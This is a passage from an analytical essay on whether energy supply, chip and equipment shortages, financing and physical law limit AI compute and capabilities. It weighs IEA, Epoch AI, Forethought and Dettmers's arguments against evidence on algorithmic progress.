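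The projection has hardly moved since 2025, when the IEA expected 945 terawatt-hours, even though investment has soared. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected 75 percent more in 2026. Kauf explains that shortages of energy equipment and computer parts are holding back growth in the near term:

| Item | What data centers need it for | The shortage |
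|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | Power from the public network | Over 2,500 gigawatts of projects of all kinds waiting worldwide |
| Gas turbines | New power plants, including ones on site | Orders up 70 percent in 2025, delivery in about 5 years |
| Transformers | Changing the grid's voltage to one the site can use | Delivery in 2 to 3 years |
| High-end memory | Feeding data to AI chips | Delivery in 1 to 2 years, shortage until at least the end of 2027 |
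| Advanced packaging | Joining processors and memory in one unit | Limited factory capacity |

The delivery times come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter, and the size of the grid connection queue comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The queue includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as large users of power. The IEA estimates that up to 1,600 gigawatts of the queue could connect fairly soon if grid operators used better equipment and allowed more flexible connections, such as those for users who agree to draw less power at busy times.

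Some developers try to avoid the queue by burning gas on site. These sites need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center uses, so that they can stay online during repairs and follow sudden changes in demand. The generators often require the same scarce turbines, and turbine manufacturers are reluctant to add much capacity soon. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6.

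The IEA's projection is hard to reconcile with recent chip sales. If sales and efficiency both continued their trends for five years, the power drawn by each year's new chips would rise about 18-fold, but the IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centers only to triple between 2025 and 2030. For the sales trend and the projection both to hold, chips would have to become about twice as efficient every year. Otherwise, chip sales must slow or the IEA's projection is too low. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, which would be a large part of the total for 2030.

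### Epoch AI's estimate of the largest training run

Total consumption does not determine how much computation one company can put into a single model. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI calculated a separate limit for each of four constraints:

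| Constraint | Main assumption | Central estimate (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts across linked US sites | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for training | 9 × 10^29 | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 tokens, including images and video | 2 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Network delays like those of current GPU clusters | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

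Power has the lowest central estimate, so it sets the limit, and chips come second. The ranges overlap so much that this order is uncertain. Data has the widest range because the compute a run needs grows with the square of the number of tokens. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, a run on D tokens takes about 0.3D² FLOP, so ten times as much text supports a run a hundred times as large. The latency limit, which comes from the time needed to process one batch after another, is too high to matter by 2030.

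For power, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and drew about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 is about 5,000 times as large. By 2030, Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain and training runs to last three times as long:

> 27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts

If efficiency and duration stayed at their 2024 values, the same run would need 135 gigawatts, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centers to draw on average in 2030. The error that made the 1999 and 2015 forecasts wrong would have made a feasible project look impossible.

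*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the power industry, forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, which agrees well with the earlier estimate. If delivered efficiency grows by 40 percent a year from 10^12 FLOP per joule in 2026, that much power gives 1.3 to 5.3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. The companies would also need power for their other work. Epoch AI estimated that AI's electricity went about equally to training, experiments and serving users, and that total US capacity for AI was only about 5 gigawatts.

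Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later argued that growth in computation, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend.

Companies may choose not to carry out a run even if it is feasible. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the size of a recent frontier run, a developer would need to increase the size of its runs almost sevenfold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. Epoch AI assumed fourfold annual growth in its original estimate.

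### Whether the United States is short of power

Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that US electricity demand had grown by less than 1 percent a year for two decades. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, told Fortune (2026) that the industry had "got out of practice on building new infrastructure". According to the same article, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, now expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years. That is 69 percent more growth than it had projected a year earlier. Because the forecast changed so much in a year, it is a poor basis for a ceiling on future AI.

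Epoch AI has since argued that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. AI companies can outbid other users and pay for quick but expensive sources, such as small gas generators or solar panels with batteries, because electricity is a small part of their costs. An H100's electricity over five years costs about a tenth as much as the chip, so doubling the price of power adds only 9 percent to the combined cost. This is a strong argument that AI companies can afford the power, but a weaker one that they can get it quickly, because spending more does not immediately increase the supply of turbines or transformers.

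The grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build it for the few hours of highest demand. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated that the US system could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut an average of 0.25 percent of their yearly consumption at peak times. That is many times the 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimated for US AI capacity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity but has difficulty delivering it to the data centers. Norris's calculation covers generation but not local bottlenecks in the wires, so a particular site may still wait years for a connection.

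Rui Ma, who founded the media company Tech Buzz China and toured China's AI industry, told Fortune (2025) that people there consider power for data centers a "solved problem". Ma is not an energy expert, and her evidence comes from meetings. The same physics applies in China as elsewhere, so any difference in power supply must come from what countries have built and how they approve new projects.

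### Physical limits, construction times and prices

Some limits on supply are physical. Every joule that a chip uses must come from somewhere and leave as heat, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. These limits leave room for AI to grow far beyond its present scale. Sharma calculates that all the energy the world uses would support 2 × 10^25 operations per second at 10^12 FLOP per joule, enough to complete Epoch AI's 2030 training run in under three hours. People need that energy for other things, but how much of it to use for computing is a choice. If data centers' power use doubled every five years from 114 gigawatts in 2030, it would take 44 years to reach the 51,000 gigawatts that would warm the planet by about 0.1°C.

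The shortages the IEA describes are mostly due to construction time. A five-year wait for a turbine limits what a company can run in 2028, but not in 2040. The same is true of transformers, transmission lines, memory factories and packaging plants. Permits and connection rules add to the wait, and governments can change them without building anything. These limits matter for forecasts of the next few years, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 depends heavily on them.

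The remaining limits are financial. Works in Progress reports that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, will cost well over $40 billion. At that rate, 5.6 gigawatts would cost nearly $200 billion, almost half of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025. The IEA notes that companies can no longer fund all data center investment themselves, so it now depends on lenders and investors who expect a return. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, because funding cannot keep rising at its current pace unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success.

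## From a limit on operations to a limit on abilities

Physics, construction times and money all cap the number of operations that computers can perform. To turn that into a cap on an ability, such as proving theorems or designing drugs, an argument needs one more premise:

> 1. No machine can perform more than N operations.
> 2. The ability takes at least M operations, whatever the method.
> 3. M is greater than N, so no machine can have the ability.

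Limits on energy, heat and data movement all constrain N, the number of operations available. People who predict a ceiling on abilities rarely give a value for M, the minimum number of operations an ability requires, and existing systems only show an upper bound on it. If a company trains a model to write good programs with 10^26 FLOP, we learn that 10^26 is enough, but someone else may later do it with 10^24.

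Experts have guessed M wrongly even for school arithmetic. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit multiplications, and at a Moscow seminar in 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov presented his conjecture that no method could do fundamentally better. Within about a week, Anatoly Karatsuba, a student in the audience, had found a method that splits each number in half and needs three half-size multiplications instead of the usual four. For 1,024-digit numbers, repeating the split ten times reduces the number of single-digit multiplications from about a million to about 59,000, though it requires some extra additions.

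Multiplication is at least a precise problem, but nobody can define tasks like "doing research" or "running a company" exactly enough to prove a lower bound on the operations they require.

### How fast the required operations have fallen

Measured progress in computing has long come from better methods as well as better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a survey in which Katja Grace examined several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem solving, and concluded that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Grace considered this estimate optimistic, partly because fields with good measurements may also progress faster. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance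 halves about every eight months.

A newer estimate is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before models score near 100 percent, so the researchers put all the models and tests on one scale:

> score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α measures how sharply scores rise around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

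To separate better methods from bigger training runs, Ho and colleagues assumed that:

> C = k ln F + b

F is the training computation in FLOP, k is the gain from extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimates of k come from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share their methods and data. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

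The uncertainty is large. The data include only four models from each Llama generation. The first two generations imply yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not identify why. Their full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The equation also assumes that a better method helps equally in small and large training runs, which they had too little data to test.

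The central figures do fit together. By the equation, the fivefold yearly growth in training computation adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to capability each year. Better methods add 0.30, and the sum of 0.57 is close to the observed 0.55. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives one case where methods evidently mattered more than size. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

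If the sixfold trend lasted five years, a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.3 × 10^22, and the training time at the one-gigawatt site would fall from 28 hours to 13 seconds. No law guarantees that the trend will continue, but anyone who claims that a ceiling on operations will stop progress has to explain why the trend should end.

### The training compute of 2026 models

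Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 supports the view that methods have become at least as important as size. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have typically overestimated the computation behind Claude. Most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took "considerably less", according to the passage that backslashN quotes. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same forum thread that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more.

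GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If training compute had grown fivefold a year for the three years after its release, runs in 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 25 times what most of these Claude models used. This shows that a developer can stay at the frontier while falling far below the trend line. The industry as a whole may still be on trend, since other companies may have trained larger models.

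Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a final training run uses only a small part of a company's compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of this pays for serving customers, and some for the experiments that lead to better methods.

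Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how those experiments matter:

> software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplied research labor tenfold and compute stayed the same, algorithmic progress would be only 3.5 times as fast. It would be 1.9 times as fast if compute grew fourfold and labor stayed the same. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, but researchers do have to run their ideas to find out which ones work, so a cap on operations would slow algorithmic progress too.

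Some methods also work better in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A sparse model might be 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one in a run of 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If a company discovers such a method early and then enlarges its runs, some of the apparent progress in methods comes from the extra computation. Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their runs have grown much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle how large the error is.

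Even effective compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Developers first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. The usual measure of the first stage is pretraining loss, which falls as prediction improves. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149.

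### Testing Forethought's sum

Forethought's estimate of 23 to 32 orders of magnitude is the most detailed attempt to say how far effective compute could grow. It adds three terms:

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | 6 | Landauer's limit |
| Chip production, energy gathered on Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity up 100-fold, energy supply up 3,000-fold |
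| Chip production, whole output of the Sun | 9 more | Energy supply up another billionfold |

The production term is generous. A 3,000-fold increase in all the energy people now use would equal about half the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, or about 8 percent if the increase applies only to electricity. But like the chip term, the production term is based on a physical quantity.

The software term works differently. Forethought starts from an estimate that a person's brain performs 10^24 FLOP while learning over a lifetime. It then guesses that a future GPT-6 will take 10^29 FLOP to train, by assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 will match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Finally, it allows for learning more efficiently than a person does:

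> from 10^29 to 10^24 FLOP: 5 orders of magnitude
>
> better data and better algorithms than the brain's: 4 to 10
>
> total: 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12

The guess of 10^29 looks much too high for current AI. If we start instead from 10^26 FLOP, which was enough for most of the Claude models of 2026, the gap to human learning shrinks from five orders of magnitude to two. The midpoint of the software term falls to 9, and the totals fall to 20 and 29.

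The figure for human learning is just as uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over about 32 years. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP could then be anywhere from equally efficient to 10,000 times less efficient than a person.

One number also cannot describe the gap for every ability. Teenagers learn to drive in tens of hours, and no AI system has learned to drive from so little practice. But no person could learn as much law, chemistry and programming in a lifetime as a leading model learns in training. For broad factual knowledge, models may already need fewer operations than people would need to learn the same amount.

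The largest part of the software term, the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, comes from an estimate by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They give plausible reasons to think there is room for improvement: people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution had to build brains from living cells. But these reasons hardly determine how much room there is. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, since no law of physics bounds the software term in either direction.

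Even if the sum is right, the same growth in compute can look moderate or absurd depending only on the scale used to measure ability. By the equation of Ho and colleagues, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.39 to capability (C), so 23 orders of magnitude would add about 8.9, or eight to nine times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But they also relate capability to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length grows as e^(3.69C), which makes it proportional to the 0.62 power of compute. The same 23 orders of magnitude would then turn a one-hour task into one of 20 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. Neither extrapolation is very reliable, because the data cover a tiny part of the range.

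### Dettmers's case against AGI

Dettmers argues that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do everything people can, will therefore never happen. His physical reason is that matter takes up space, so resources become harder to add in one place as they crowd one another. His other reason is that ideas in a mature field mostly refine earlier ones, so each adds less than the last. His example is physics, where experiments now cost billions of dollars and have not explained dark matter.

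Dettmers applies the same rule to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Such a system would also need resources to improve itself, and each step would take more than the one before. He expects it to fill gaps in what people can do without extending the frontier. This reasoning, together with his view that chips have almost stopped improving, led him to suggest in 2025 that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau.

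The relation between capability and compute supports part of his argument. In the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is capability and F is compute, each equal increase in C requires multiplying F by the same factor. Without better methods, one year of recent progress, a gain of 0.55 in C, would take about 26 times as much computation. No company could afford to repeat that increase for many years in a row.

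The equation also shows where the argument falls short. Even with F fixed, b still rises, recently by about 0.3 a year. Dettmers replies that new methods face diminishing returns as well, which may be true, but these can set in slowly, as they have in his own field. Whether progress is linear also depends on the scale, because progress that is linear in C is exponential in the length of tasks. Most importantly, we cannot tell from a steep cost curve how far away AGI is. If it is one step beyond present systems, even a 26-fold increase could be affordable, but if it is ten steps beyond, hardware alone will never be enough. Dettmers does not estimate this distance, so he gives no value for M.

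### What happened after the suggested plateau

The results of 2026 do not look like a plateau. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which one of its models settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about linear operators that had been open for decades. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. Dettmers had written that most things in an established sub-area have already been thought, and specialists had studied this problem's sub-area thoroughly.

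Progress in cyber tasks was equally fast. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access, so the test is weaker evidence about attacks on a company that is watching for intruders.

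Progress in pretraining also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each token, on average, in text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Measures of capability did not accelerate as much, and researchers disagree about why.

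The evidence on research automation is harder to interpret. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in research at Anthropic. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as showing that progress is already twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much.

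Two critics offer other explanations. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computation, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under half. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. That speedup coincided with reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may be a later effect of the same technique. All three accounts accept that progress became faster, but they disagree about whether AI caused this and therefore about whether faster progress will keep leading to further acceleration.

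None of this refutes Dettmers's claim about AGI as he defines it. Proofs and break-ins are digital tasks in which a computer can check success quickly, which makes them unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. Many other kinds of work can't be checked this way. Dettmers wrote in January 2026 that agents should write more than 90 percent of code and text, but also that he had spent over 100 hours trying to automate his email and found Gmail faster.

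His definition of AGI includes physical work, about which theorems and simulated networks provide almost no evidence. He argues that data about the physical world costs too much to collect, and that most unsolved problems in robotics, such as stitching sleeves onto T-shirts, are not worth solving commercially. Both arguments concern economic limits rather than physical ones. People learn to sew with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, so no physical law prevents a machine with suitable hands from doing the same. Robots may still remain poor at sewing for years because nobody pays for the data.

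### Limits that do reach abilities

Some limits apply to abilities directly, and greater intelligence does not remove them. They come from mathematics, from the behavior of particular systems, and from the time events take.

In computational complexity theory, mathematicians have proved how fast the work needed to solve some problems must grow as the problem gets larger. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for chess on an n × n board, any method that always finds the best move takes time that grows exponentially with a power of n. On a large enough board, perfect play is therefore beyond any computer that physics allows. But the proof only covers perfect play from every possible position, so it doesn't rule out a program that beats every human on the ordinary board. Programs have done that for many years without playing perfectly.

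One can fill in both N and M for a trial-and-error search for a secret key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. If a conventional computer erases just one bit per guess at Landauer's limit, trying them all takes about 3 × 10^56 joules, which is the Sun's entire output for some 3 × 10^22 years. A quantum computer would need only about 2^128 steps, and no quantum method can do fundamentally better by guessing alone. But it would have to take most of those steps one after another, which would take about 10^19 years at a trillion steps per second. The bound applies only to guessing. An attacker might instead exploit a cipher's mathematical structure, and nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no such weakness.

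**Chaos.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If λ is their growth rate, a forecast stays useful for about:

> time = (1/λ) × ln(largest acceptable error / initial error)

Because of the logarithm, measuring ten times as precisely extends a forecast by only a fixed amount of time. The limit is stricter for weather, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz calculated in 1969 that this restricts detailed forecasts to about two weeks, however precise the measurements. AI has greatly reduced the computation that forecasts need. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced ten-day forecasts in under a minute on a single chip and beat the leading conventional system on most measures. This did not remove Lorenz's limit, but a smarter forecaster can still predict averages, such as next summer's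 typical temperature, and prepare for several outcomes.

**Signal delay.** Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth. If a rover on Mars starts to slide down a slope, a response from a computer on Earth cannot reach it in less than 6 minutes, however fast the computer is. Engineers can avoid this delay by putting the computer in the rover, but the delay then limits how quickly machines on the two planets can coordinate their decisions.

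Some facts can be learned only from experiments that take time. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published, but US regulators did not authorize it until December. In the main trial, researchers gave about 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and waited for people to catch the disease. Of the 196 who did, 185 had received the placebo. A better designer could have saved at most a few days at the start. Part of the delay came from ethical rules, since deliberately infecting volunteers would have shortened the wait. But even then, people take days to fall ill, and rare side effects show up only in large groups.

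How many experiments an AI could skip depends on how well theory already predicts the result. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached it. Engineers still needed many experiments to build the rocket, though he had needed none to learn that it was possible. Epoch AI complains that futurists have thought hard about how capable AI will become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It suggests choosing one technology, stating what the AI workers can do, and estimating how long they would take. The only public example it could find is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labor could double within weeks.
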